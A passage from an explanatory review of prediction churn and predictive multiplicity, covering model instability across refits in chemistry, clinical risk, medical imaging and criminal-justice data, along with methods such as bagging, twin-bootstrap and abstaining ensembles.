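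Churn, the share of examples on which two models' predictions differ, can vary widely for the same pair of accuracies. In an example from Cormier and colleagues, one model is 90% accurate and its replacement 91%. If the replacement errs only where the old model did, both are wrong on 9% of examples and churn is 1%. If they never err on the same example, churn is 19%. A developer can confirm the improvement by labelling about ten disagreements when churn is 1%, but needs almost 1,000 when it is 19%.

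To reduce churn, Cormier and colleagues changed the targets used to train the new model. The target blends the correct label with the old model's prediction if the old model was right, and is the correct label at reduced strength if it was wrong. In nine comparisons on web data, this cut churn by 14% to 46% with little change in accuracy. The method needs an earlier model worth staying close to, which a lab starting to study a new property may not have.

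### Nine chemistry data sets

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured churn on two-class chemistry problems, such as predicting whether a molecule blocks a given enzyme. They split each data set into a training pool and a set of test molecules. They then drew ten bootstrap samples from the pool and trained a small network on each, with a different seed for each network, which gave 45 pairs of networks to compare.

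| Data set and property | Molecules in training pool | Accuracy | Average difference in accuracy between refits, in points | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI (liver injury) | 304 | 72.4% | 4.1 | 16.8% |
| CYP2D6 (broken down by a liver enzyme) | 427 | 75.2% | 4.2 | 13.3% |
| Pgp (blocks a transport protein) | 780 | 84.2% | 2.0 | 10.3% |
| BACE (blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's) | 968 | 77.9% | 1.8 | 16.1% |
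| TADF (light-emitting materials) | 1,007 | 80.6% | 1.3 | 12.7% |
| MOF-thermal (heat stability of porous materials) | 1,251 | 71.8% | 1.5 | 21.8% |
| BBB-Martins (passes from blood to brain) | 1,300 | 86.7% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| BBBP (passes from blood to brain) | 1,305 | 83.8% | 1.5 | 8.5% |
| AMES (causes mutations) | 4,658 | 77.9% | 1.6 | 15.2% |

Two refits differ in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points but disagree on 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules, so comparing only their accuracy would miss most of the differences in their predictions.

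Prastalo and Jablonka started with 17 data sets and kept those where the network was at least five percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common class, and where the test set had at least 60 molecules. One of the data sets they excluded, on removing solvent from porous materials, seems to pass this filter. The network was 70.9% accurate on it, compared with 58.9% for always guessing the more common class.

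The churn formula also gives the number of errors that two refits share. On BACE, each refit gets 22.1% of the molecules wrong and churn is 16.1%, so both are wrong on about 14%. Across the nine data sets, between 61% and 74% of one refit's errors recur in another, and churn can't detect these shared errors.

More training data reduced churn only a little. As the BACE pool grew from 200 molecules to 968, churn fell from 18.2% to 16.1%, with a low of 14.9% at 800. Churn was also higher for the rarer class in unbalanced data sets. On CYP2D6, where 30% of the test molecules are positive, churn was 25.1% for positive molecules and 8.2% for negative ones.

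### How many of the top ten stay the same

A lab that can make only ten molecules needs their ranking by score as well as their predicted labels. For each refit, Prastalo and Jablonka listed the ten test molecules with the highest predicted probability of being active, their term for the positive class. They measured the top-k overlap between two refits' lists, which is the number of molecules on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share m molecules, the overlap is m / (20 − m), so an overlap of J means about 20J / (1 + J) shared molecules.

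| Data set | Test molecules | Active in the test set | Active in the top ten | Overlap between refits | Shared molecules, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 76 | 47% | 90% | 0.56 | 7.2 |
| CYP2D6 | 106 | 30% | 67% | 0.44 | 6.1 |
| MOF-thermal | 627 | 48% | 73% | 0.33 | 5.0 |
| Pgp | 194 | 53% | 100% | 0.24 | 3.9 |
| BACE | 242 | 44% | 92% | 0.24 | 3.9 |
| TADF | 428 | 50% | 99% | 0.24 | 3.9 |
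| BBBP | 326 | 78% | 98% | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| BBB-Martins | 324 | 78% | 96% | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| AMES | 1,164 | 51% | 89% | 0.03 | 0.6 |

On AMES, the top tens from two refits often share no molecules. Test set size partly explains the difference between data sets. Two random lists of ten would share 1.3 molecules on average if drawn from the 76 in the DILI test set, but fewer than 0.1 if drawn from the 1,164 in the AMES test set. AMES also has about 590 active molecules that could fill the ten places, so many of the top scores are probably close together.

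An unstable list can still be good. On Pgp, two refits share only about four of their ten molecules, yet every molecule on every list is active. A lab that needs ten active molecules could use any of these lists. If it needs the most potent ones, the labels can't show whether the lists are equally good, because they record only whether a molecule is active. By contrast, the CYP2D6 lists are among the most stable, but a third of their molecules are inactive.

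A high score also means different things on different datasets. On DILI and AMES, the top ten are the molecules most likely to be toxic, so a drug chemist would use the list to decide what to avoid.

### Bagging and twin-bootstrap

Prastalo and Jablonka tested several ways to reduce churn. They used bagging with two or five networks, and deep ensembles of five networks all trained on the same bootstrap sample.

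They also propose a method called twin-bootstrap, which trains two networks together on separate bootstrap samples and averages their predictions. Its loss is

L = L_A + L_B + λD,

where L_A and L_B are the two networks' usual cross-entropy losses and D measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are. With λ = 0 this is ordinary bagging with two networks. A larger λ puts more pressure on the networks to agree, including on molecules that only one of them has in its own sample. Prastalo and Jablonka chose the largest of six values that kept accuracy on BACE within two points of a single network's, which was 300, and used it on the other data sets too.

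They repeated the experiment on three splits of the molecules into a training pool and a test set. Their main table is captioned as an average over the three splits, but its figures match those of one split. The table here averages their results for the separate splits and gives churn in percent.

| Data set | One network | Deep ensemble of five | Bagging of two | Bagging of five | Twin-bootstrap |
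|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 16.8 | 16.5 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| CYP2D6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Pgp | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| BACE | 15.6 | 15.3 | 11.7 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| TADF | 13.4 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| MOF-thermal | 21.8 | 17.6 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 7.4 |
| BBB-Martins | 8.3 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| BBBP | 8.3 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| AMES | 15.7 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 6.9 |

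Bagging five networks roughly halved churn on every data set. Twin-bootstrap reduced churn more than bagging did on six of the nine data sets. It needs only two networks for each prediction and takes about twice as long to train as a single network, compared with five times as long for bagging. The deep ensembles had almost no effect on churn except on MOF-thermal.

Bagging improved the top-ten lists less than the labels. On Pgp, the overlap was 0.24 for single networks and 0.23 for bagged models, as expected if the top scores are nearly tied. On AMES, it rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Twin-bootstrap raised the overlap to between 0.45 and 0.69 on all nine data sets. However, Prastalo and Jablonka give hit rates only for single networks, so it is unclear whether the more stable lists contain as many active molecules.

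Bagging did not reduce accuracy. Twin-bootstrap with λ = 300 lowered it by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 on MOF-thermal, where it also produced one of its largest reductions in churn. On BACE, twin-bootstrap lowered churn by about 10 points but the error rate by only 1.2. Most of the predictions it stabilized must therefore have been split about evenly between right and wrong, both before and after.

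A value of λ that works for one kind of network can greatly reduce the accuracy of another. Setting λ = 300 lowered accuracy by 16 points for a network that takes molecular graphs as input and by about 26 points for a pretrained photograph classifier. Repeating the selection procedure gave λ = 10 for both networks, which cut the photograph classifier's churn from 11.1% to 5.0% and lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 87.2%.

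Prastalo and Jablonka also simulated a lab that tests one molecule at a time and retrains its model after each result. The models predicted a numerical property, such as solubility, and the lab always tested the molecule with the highest prediction. They ran the simulation 20 times for each method, starting from the same 50 measured molecules and testing ten more. The table gives the average best value found, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

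| Property | One network | Bagging of five | Twin-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 1.50 (0.17) | 1.57 (0.00) | 1.57 (0.00) |
| Hydration energy | 2.50 (0.55) | 3.11 (0.18) | 2.74 (0.36) |
| Lipophilicity | 3.94 (0.08) | 3.95 (0.09) | 3.91 (0.05) |

For hydration energy, bagging found clearly better molecules and gave more consistent results. For lipophilicity, twin-bootstrap was the most consistent method but had the lowest average, by a small margin.

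### Bagging from a shared pool

Prastalo and Jablonka conclude that varying the data reduces churn and varying only the seed doesn't. Their protocol gives bagging an advantage that makes this comparison unfair. (This objection is an inference from the protocol and does not come from the paper.)

Churn here means the disagreement between models trained on two independent data sets. Only one pool of molecules is available, so bootstrap samples stand in for new data sets. A single network trains on one sample, and the networks in a deep ensemble all share one. But a bagged model uses five samples, which together contain more than 99% of the pool's molecules, so two bagged models have seen practically the same data. With enough networks in each, their predictions would become identical, however much a new data set might change them.

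The arithmetic of averaging predicts most of bagging's benefit. Averaging independent refits cuts the standard deviation of a prediction by 29% with two refits and 55% with five. For numerical properties, Prastalo and Jablonka measured churn as the average absolute difference between two models' predictions. Bagging reduced churn by 29% to 32% with two networks and by 55% to 58% with five.

As a simplified example, suppose a single network's prediction has a variance of 1, which is the sum of a part due to the data sample and a part due to the seed.

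| Variance of the prediction | Data 0.8, seed 0.2 | Data 0.2, seed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deep ensemble of five, all on one sample | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Bagging of five, drawn from the whole pool | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bagging of five, drawn from one sample | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Bagging from the whole pool gives 0.20 in both cases, so its success can't be used to tell where the variation comes from. A lab with a single data set would have to bag from that one sample, which does slightly worse than a deep ensemble here. In practice, bagging from one sample may do better than this calculation suggests, because averaging over resamples can smooth out a model whose predictions change abruptly with small changes in its data.

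A nested bootstrap would provide a fair test. The researcher would draw ten outer samples from the pool and treat each as the only data available. They would train every method on each outer sample, with bagging and twin-bootstrap drawing their own bootstrap samples from it. Churn between each method's ten models would show how that method responds to a new data set. Each bagged network would see only about 47% of the pool's distinct molecules, so the researcher would need to compare accuracy as well.

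Twin-bootstrap has the same advantage to a lesser degree, since its two samples together cover about 86% of the pool. Prastalo and Jablonka removed this advantage in an additional experiment by giving both networks the same bootstrap sample, as in a deep ensemble, while keeping the penalty on disagreement. Across 11 data sets, churn fell by 5.3 points on average, compared with 7.7 points for the standard version, and it fell on every data set except DILI. The penalty therefore seems to make predictions less sensitive to the sample, and about two thirds of twin-bootstrap's benefit doesn't depend on seeing more of the pool.

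### Why seeds matter less on these data

The objection to the bagging results doesn't apply to the deep ensembles. If seeds had caused much of the churn, averaging the predictions of five models trained with different seeds would have reduced it. If churn is proportional to the standard deviation of the predictions, the results imply that seeds account for at most about 12% of the variance on eight data sets and about 43% on MOF-thermal.

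Jain and Bates found the opposite on images and news articles, where seeds contributed more than resampling on all four data sets. Small training sets can't fully explain the difference, because seeds also contributed more on their set of 900 skin lesion images, which is close in size to the BACE pool of 968 molecules.

The resampling method may matter more. Prastalo and Jablonka's bootstrap samples leave some molecules out entirely, while Jain and Bates gave every record some weight. A network can't learn from a missing example, but giving an example less weight may hardly change the fit if the network can fit nearly all its training examples.

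Most of the chemistry networks are also small and take as input a fixed fingerprint, a list of which structural fragments a molecule contains. Training them from different seeds may therefore produce less varied solutions than training an image network, which has to learn its own features.

The two studies also use different measures, churn and mutual information. Predictions of 49% and 51% count as a full disagreement in churn but add almost nothing to mutual information. To separate these explanations, one could train the chemistry networks with several seeds on each of several resamples, using both kinds of resampling, and compute both measures.

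### Reviewing the least stable predictions

A lab can also keep its existing model and use a second refit to decide which predictions a chemist should check. On BACE, two refits disagree on about 16 molecules in 100, and one of them is wrong each time. If the chemist always finds the right answer, checking those 16 corrects about 8 of the existing model's 22 errors, compared with 3 or 4 if the lab picks 16 molecules at random. Checking only disagreements misses the 14 errors that both refits make, some of which a random check could catch.

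Prastalo and Jablonka measured how many label changes, not errors, such a review would catch. When they ranked molecules by how often their labels changed between refits, the top 30% accounted for 58% to 100% of all changes. This is the best possible result for these refits, because they used the same ten to rank the molecules and to count the changes. A ranking based on only two refits caught 48% to 83%. Two refits can only agree or disagree about a molecule, so they can't rank the many molecules on which they agree.

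Choosing molecules by the entropy of a single network's prediction takes less compute than choosing them by churn, because it needs no second refit. The tenth of molecules with the highest entropy accounted for 21% to 47% of the changes, compared with 25% to 60% for the tenth with the highest churn. On DILI the two were almost equal, at 29% and 30%, so another refit would help little there.

### Molecules unlike the training data

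Prastalo and Jablonka also tested twin-bootstrap on out-of-distribution molecules. These presumably had scaffolds (core ring structures) absent from the training pool, since they grouped the molecules in most data sets by scaffold. TADF and MOF-thermal had no separate test, and their out-of-distribution figures repeat the ordinary ones.

On the other seven data sets, with λ tuned for each, twin-bootstrap had 3.2 to 11.7 points less churn on these molecules than single networks. Its accuracy was 1.5 points lower on Pgp and 0.1 to 4.7 points higher on the rest. Using λ = 300 instead of the tuned value lowered accuracy on out-of-distribution molecules by 6.0 points on DILI and 4.1 points on Pgp.

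These figures are differences between methods, so they don't show whether single networks become less stable on unfamiliar molecules. Prastalo and Jablonka caution that their churn measure doesn't describe stability when the molecules a lab later studies come from a different population than the training molecules, and that this stability must be measured separately.

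## Decisions about patients, borrowers and defendants

Doctors, banks and courts use models to help decide whom to treat, who gets a loan and who is likely to reoffend. They usually rely on one model each, though another refit might have given some people a different answer. Predictive multiplicity means that about equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. The evidence on medical images comes from neural networks, but most of the evidence on patients' risk scores and on defendants comes from regression models and random forests, which average many decision trees.

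### Refitting a clinical risk model

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease or will have some outcome, such as death within 30 days. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, give a procedure for checking how much each estimate depends on which patients happened to be in the data:

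1. Use the finished model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the original patients.
3. Build a new model from this sample in the same way as the first, repeating any tuning and any selection of predictors.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every original patient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Plot each patient's new estimates against the original one, and compute the average absolute difference.

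If p is a patient's original estimate and p₁ to p_B are the estimates from the B new models, the average absolute difference is

(1/B) Σ_b |p_b − p|.

Suppose a patient's original risk is 0.20 and five refits give 0.08, 0.25, 0.15, 0.31 and 0.19. The refits differ from the original by 0.12, 0.05, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.01, an average of 0.068. If doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 0.10, one refit in five would reverse the decision. Riley and Collins call this share the classification instability index.

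In the plot, the estimates of a stable model lie close to the diagonal, and those of an unstable one spread far above and below it. Developers can also draw the range that contains 95% of each patient's estimates. Riley and Collins call this a stability interval rather than a confidence interval, because it describes how much the model varies and is not meant to contain the patient's true risk.

### Sample size and the spread of risks

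Riley and Collins tried the procedure on records of 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted models with seven predictors, such as age and low blood pressure, to all the patients and to random subsets. One version used a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors, often to zero.

| Patients | Deaths | Model | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
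| 40,830 | 2,851 | Logistic regression | 0.0027 |
| 752 | 53 | Logistic regression with a lasso penalty | 0.019 |
| 752 | 53 | Random forest, default settings | 0.047 |
| 752 | 53 | Random forest, trees at most three levels deep | 0.019 |
| 300 | 21 | Logistic regression | 0.03 |

With 300 patients, the average difference was nearly half the average risk of death. For a patient whose original predicted risk was 0.5, the refitted models predicted risks from 0.1 to 0.8.

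The 752 patients were the minimum sample size given by a standard formula for these predictors. Even so, patients with an original risk of 0.4 had a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.6. The formula is designed to estimate average risk precisely and keep overfitting low, but precise estimates for individuals require far more data.

The default random forest was the least stable model in the table, even though it averages 100 trees. Patients with an original risk of 0.1 got estimates from 0 to 0.5. Limiting tree depth made the forest as stable as the lasso regression, but holding out 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate it raised the average difference from 0.019 to 0.045.

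Riley and Collins also ran a simulation in which they knew every person's true risk and could draw fresh samples instead of bootstrap samples. For someone with a true risk of about 0.5, models fitted to 100 people gave estimates from 0.14 to 0.85. None of these experiments used neural networks.

### A patient near the treatment threshold

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, examined how much heart attack patients' estimated risks varied when a model was refitted. With data from only 500 people, the refits gave a patient with an estimated risk of 0.2 new estimates from about 0 to 0.8. With all 40,830 patients, the range was 0.15 to 0.25. If doctors treat patients at a risk of 0.1 or more, 15% to 20% of the refits on the small data set would put some patients with an estimate of 0.2 below the threshold.

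The usual measure of performance, the c-statistic, did not reveal this. It is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The c-statistic was 0.82 for the model fitted to 500 patients and 0.80 for the one fitted to everyone, and 95% of the refits from the small data set scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

A wide range matters less if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* gives the example of a child with an estimated risk of 0.2 and a 95% range of 0.10 to 0.30. The threshold for high risk was 0.08, so the child counts as high-risk across the whole range. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* applies the same idea to study planning. If doctors prescribe statins at a risk of 0.1, a range of 0.3 to 0.95 might be acceptable, but a range of 0.05 to 0.3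 might not.

In later guidance, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend that every model indicate how uncertain its estimates are. They don't recommend telling every patient, since some people find the information confusing or distressing. Members of the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to be told. One recalled hearing that a relative had a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure could have been.

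The guidance also shows that refits can change the estimate itself. In its example, a man will choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives 0.051, which favours a biopsy, but the average over bootstrapped refits is 0.047, which favours waiting.

A threshold of 0.05 means that he considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer as 19, then at a risk of 0.047 the expected harm is 0.95 with a biopsy and 0.89 without. The choice has changed, but the difference in expected harm is small. The calculation uses only his average risk, so the spread of the refits doesn't affect which option is better now. The spread does indicate whether he should get more information first, because a patient whose refits range from 0 to 0.8 has much more to gain from another test than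 one whose refits are all near 0.05.

Averaging refits gives a more stable risk model than a single equation, but one that is harder to interpret. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes using bootstrap samples during training instead, to produce one stable model that doctors can still inspect.

### Neural networks for medical images

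Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks on abdominal CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer.

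The table shows the combinations with the fewest and the most unstable predictions. Its last column is churn.

| Images and network | Images on which the 50 networks did not all agree | Images on which two random networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ConvNeXt | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Breast ultrasounds, EfficientNetB2 | 50% | 10.6% |

The first percentage counts every patient whose diagnosis could have been different, so unlike churn, it can only rise as researchers train more networks.

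Lockfisch and colleagues argue that picking the network with the best validation accuracy is arbitrary. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy varied by up to 16 points between seeds, but the test set has only 156 images. In the main experiment, all but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best one, judged by whether their confidence intervals overlapped with its interval.

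That is a lenient standard, as they acknowledge. They also used a paired test, which compares two networks on the same images and detects smaller differences. Under that test, only 12% of the other ConvNeXt networks for CT scans were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. Some of that difference is probably luck with the test images, but the results don't establish that all the networks are equally good.

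Larger networks were more stable when they were also more accurate. On retinal scans, moving from EfficientNetB0 to the larger B4 raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays neither figure changed much, but about 5% of the images switched between full agreement and some disagreement. An upgrade can therefore leave overall accuracy and agreement about the same while changing which patients get unstable predictions.

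Lockfisch and colleagues consider bootstrapping largely infeasible for modern networks because Riley and Collins recommend at least 200 refits. But changing only the seed doesn't measure the effect of varying the training data, and these networks also started with the same weights in every layer except the last. The figures therefore probably understate the total instability.

### Intensive-care patients unlike the training data

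Disagreement between refits is also an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar patients. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained neural networks to predict deaths in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used two American datasets, MIMIC-III, from one Boston hospital, and eICU, from many hospitals. They tested whether the networks were more uncertain about patients unlike those in the training data, measuring uncertainty with methods that included ensembles trained from different seeds, bootstrapped ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

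One test multiplied a randomly chosen measurement by 10 to 10,000 to imitate a data error. Most of the networks and ensembles became more confident as the error grew, so their uncertainty was much worse than guessing at identifying the corrupted records. The theorem about ReLU networks predicts similar behaviour far from the training data. Two simple models, which estimate how common a record's measurements are, detected the errors much better.

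In the other, more realistic tests, Ulmer and colleagues removed a group of patients, such as emergency admissions, from the training data and used it only for testing. No method reliably recognized the missing groups, except for newborns, whose measurements differed most from the rest. The networks were barely better than guessing at recognizing emergency admissions as unfamiliar. They also predicted deaths less well in this group, with a c-statistic of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients overall.

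Many of these patients resembled other patients on most measurements, so even the models of common measurements were poor at detecting them. The tests are from 2020 and don't cover later methods, but they show why a hospital shouldn't take agreement among refits as evidence that a model suits a new group of patients.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Researchers who study credit and criminal justice often consider every model of a given type that is almost as accurate as the best one, instead of retraining with new seeds or data.

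Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures relative to a baseline model, the one a developer would normally use. A model counts as competing if its error rate exceeds the baseline's by at most a chosen tolerance, such as one percentage point.

- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different prediction from the baseline.
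- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

The table shows predictions for six borrowers. Model A is the baseline, and each model is wrong about one person.

| Borrower | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Conflict with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | Repay | Repay | Repay | No |
| 2 | Repaid | Repay | Default | Repay | Yes |
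| 3 | Repaid | Default | Repay | Repay | Yes |
| 4 | Defaulted | Default | Default | Repay | Yes |
| 5 | Defaulted | Default | Default | Default | No |
| 6 | Defaulted | Default | Default | Default | No |

Borrowers 2, 3 and 4 each get a different prediction from at least one competing model, so ambiguity is 3/6, or 50%. Models B and C each differ from A on two borrowers, so discrepancy is 2/6, or 33%.

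Adding a model D whose only mistake is to predict that borrower 5 will repay raises ambiguity to 67% but leaves discrepancy at 33%. Like churn, discrepancy can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, which here is 1/6 + 1/6. Ambiguity has no such limit, because each additional model can change the prediction for a different person.

Marx and colleagues computed both measures exactly for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They used eight data sets on defendants and released prisoners in the United States, including COMPAS, which the news organization ProPublica published in 2016. With a tolerance of one point, ambiguity for predicting rearrest in COMPAS was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across the eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

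These figures are worst cases, because the search looks for a model that changes each person's prediction, even if a developer would be unlikely to fit it. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, which is closer to normal practice. Across those models, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. The exact search is useful for ruling out conflict, since a small sample of models can miss it, but 44% isn't the share of defendants whose prediction an ordinary refit would change.

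Adding a second criterion may not single out one model either. Marx and colleagues searched the competing models for the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and other defendants, and 102 models were within one point of that minimum.

Ambiguity is much higher for some groups than for others, but the groups vary with the outcome and the models. For violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found that ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which adapts the measures to risk scores, reports 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people when predicting rearrest. A developer therefore has to measure ambiguity separately for each group and model.

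### Bootstrapped predictions for defendants

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, return to bootstrapped refits. They define self-consistency as the chance that two refits, each trained on a different sample, give a person the same label. If B₀ of B refits predict one label and B₁ predict the other, the estimate is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

The probability that two randomly chosen refits agree about a person is 1 if all the refits agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 refits, it falls below 0.7 when at least 19 disagree with the majority.

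For random forests trained on COMPAS, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was effectively 0.5, so their predicted label was close to a coin toss. The distribution was practically the same across racial groups. On Old Adult, another standard data set in fairness research, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

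Self-consistency can be low even when the estimated risk is stable. Suppose a defendant's estimated risk averages 0.51 over many refits, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model predicts rearrest above 0.50. If the estimates are normally distributed, 42% of refits predict no rearrest, although most put the risk between 0.46 and 0.56. Another defendant's label might be just as unstable because the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.9. Better data might settle the second defendant's label, but the refits largely agree that the first defendant's risk is close to 0.5, which the label doesn't show.

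Cooper and colleagues also question much of the research on fair classification, which often defines fairness as equal error rates between groups. They report that most of the usual benchmark data sets are already close to fair by such measures after accounting for variation between refits. Some apparent unfairness in earlier studies may therefore have come from the particular model the researchers happened to fit. But predictions for individuals can be arbitrary even when error rates are equal, as they were in COMPAS.

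### Ensembles that may abstain

A developer can train several models and refer a case to a person when the models disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues used a strict rule in which an ensemble gives a diagnosis only if all its networks agree. The table shows how often the ensemble would give a diagnosis, depending on the share of all possible refits that produce the more common one.

| Share of refits that favour the more common diagnosis | Ensemble of five gives a diagnosis | Ensemble of ten gives a diagnosis |
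|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% |

When the refits are evenly split, an ensemble of ten almost always abstains and refers the patient, as it should. But when 90% of refits agree, the ensemble gives a diagnosis 35% of the time and abstains otherwise, depending on the seeds. Abstention therefore makes contradictory diagnoses rare, but which patients are referred is partly arbitrary.

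Two single ResNet-50 networks agreed on 94.6% of retinal scans. When an ensemble of ten gave a diagnosis rather than abstaining, a second ensemble of ten gave the same one 96.2% of the time. For EfficientNetB2 on breast ultrasounds, agreement fell from 89.4% for single networks to 87.0% for ensembles. The ensemble figures count an abstention by the second ensemble as a disagreement, so they overstate how often two ensembles contradict each other.

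*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2022) replaces unanimity with a statistical test, which Lockfisch and colleagues suggest may suit deployment better. The test compares the counts of the two most common predictions and calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if refits were equally likely to give either one. The ensemble abstains unless that probability is below a chosen level. The table gives the smallest majority that passes a two-sided test at 5%.

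| Number of models | Smallest majority that passes | Probability under an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None (5–0 fails) | 6.3% for 5–0 |
| 10 | 9–1 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 4.1% |
| 100 | 61–39 | 3.5% |

Passing the test means that another large ensemble would probably have the same majority, even if that majority is small. With 100 models, the ensemble gives an answer even if 39 of them disagree, and with 10,000 models a split of 51% to 49% is enough.

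Cooper and colleagues instead abstain when self-consistency is low. A 61–39 split has a self-consistency of 0.52, so they would refer that case at any reasonable cut-off. The test is suitable for giving the same answer whichever ensemble the developer trains, but a minimum self-consistency is better for avoiding automated decisions about people on whom the models are divided.

Neither rule detects a mistake that all the models share. Lockfisch and colleagues found such mistakes on the chest X-rays, where the models in the ensembles kept agreeing on wrong diagnoses for some images.

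### Do arbitrary decisions wrong people?

The case against relying on one model is that something irrelevant to a person, such as a random seed, can determine how that person is treated. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that this is especially troubling in medicine, where patients are entitled to informed consent and consistent, evidence-based care. They argue that a patient can't meaningfully consent to a decision if the reasons for it change unpredictably between equally valid models.

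Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a reply from *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself, but becomes a moral problem when some other right entitles the person to a non-arbitrary one. On this view, a patient may have a stronger complaint than someone randomly denied a minor benefit.

Variation between models can help people. Suppose half of all equally accurate models would reject a borrower who applies to ten banks. If all ten banks use the same model, the borrower has a 50% chance of ten rejections. If each bank trains its own model and the predictions are independent, that chance is about 0.1%. Replacing the ten models with one large, stable ensemble would make the decisions more consistent, but it could lead all ten banks to reject the borrower.

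The harm from an unstable decision depends on why it is unstable. If a refit moves the estimated risk of the man considering a biopsy from 0.051 to 0.047, the decision changes but his expected outcome hardly does. A patient whose estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 may miss a treatment they clearly need. A defendant close to the threshold differs from the man considering a biopsy because the court bears the consequences of a wrong release, while the defendant bears those of a wrong detention. Release and detention can therefore be nearly equal for the court but very unequal for the defendant.

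Riley and colleagues point out that a model can benefit a population even if its individual predictions are unstable. Prescribing statins above a 10% risk may reduce heart disease overall, although another model would have selected somewhat different people. This is a good reason to keep using such a model if the alternative is to treat people without any estimate. It is a weaker reason if the developer could easily make the predictions more stable, for instance by averaging several refits.

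Instability alone does not make a model worse than the doctor or judge who would otherwise decide. Human decisions can vary too, so a fair comparison would measure the variation in both. Lockfisch and colleagues did not study how unstable predictions affect doctors' decisions or patients' health.

### Legal duties and researchers' proposals

The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk many systems that assess creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending, and many medical devices that use AI. Once the relevant rules apply, these systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently in both respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use and design the system so that people can oversee it.

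The Act doesn't expressly require a provider to retrain a model and report how many predictions change. One could argue that a model whose predictions depend heavily on the seed isn't robust, but a provider could answer that its accuracy is the same with every seed. Lockfisch and colleagues leave the question of how far the Act already covers the problem to legal experts.

Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as test error, so that the people affected can challenge a prediction or have a say in which model is used. They also suggest that developers consider giving people the favourable prediction when models conflict. In the example with models A, B and C, the lender would then approve borrowers 1 to 4, who include everyone who repaid and one person who defaulted. With an ambiguity of 44%, the same policy could be expensive for a bank, and a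 court might have to release many people whom most models classify as high-risk.

In medicine, developers also have a reporting guideline, though it is not a law. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what studies of clinical prediction models should report. According to Riley and colleagues, its recommendations cover any instability assessment the researchers carried out. A hospital choosing between two models of similar accuracy could use such reports to pick the more stable one, but it would still need to test that model on its own patients.

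## Reward models that choose a language model's answers

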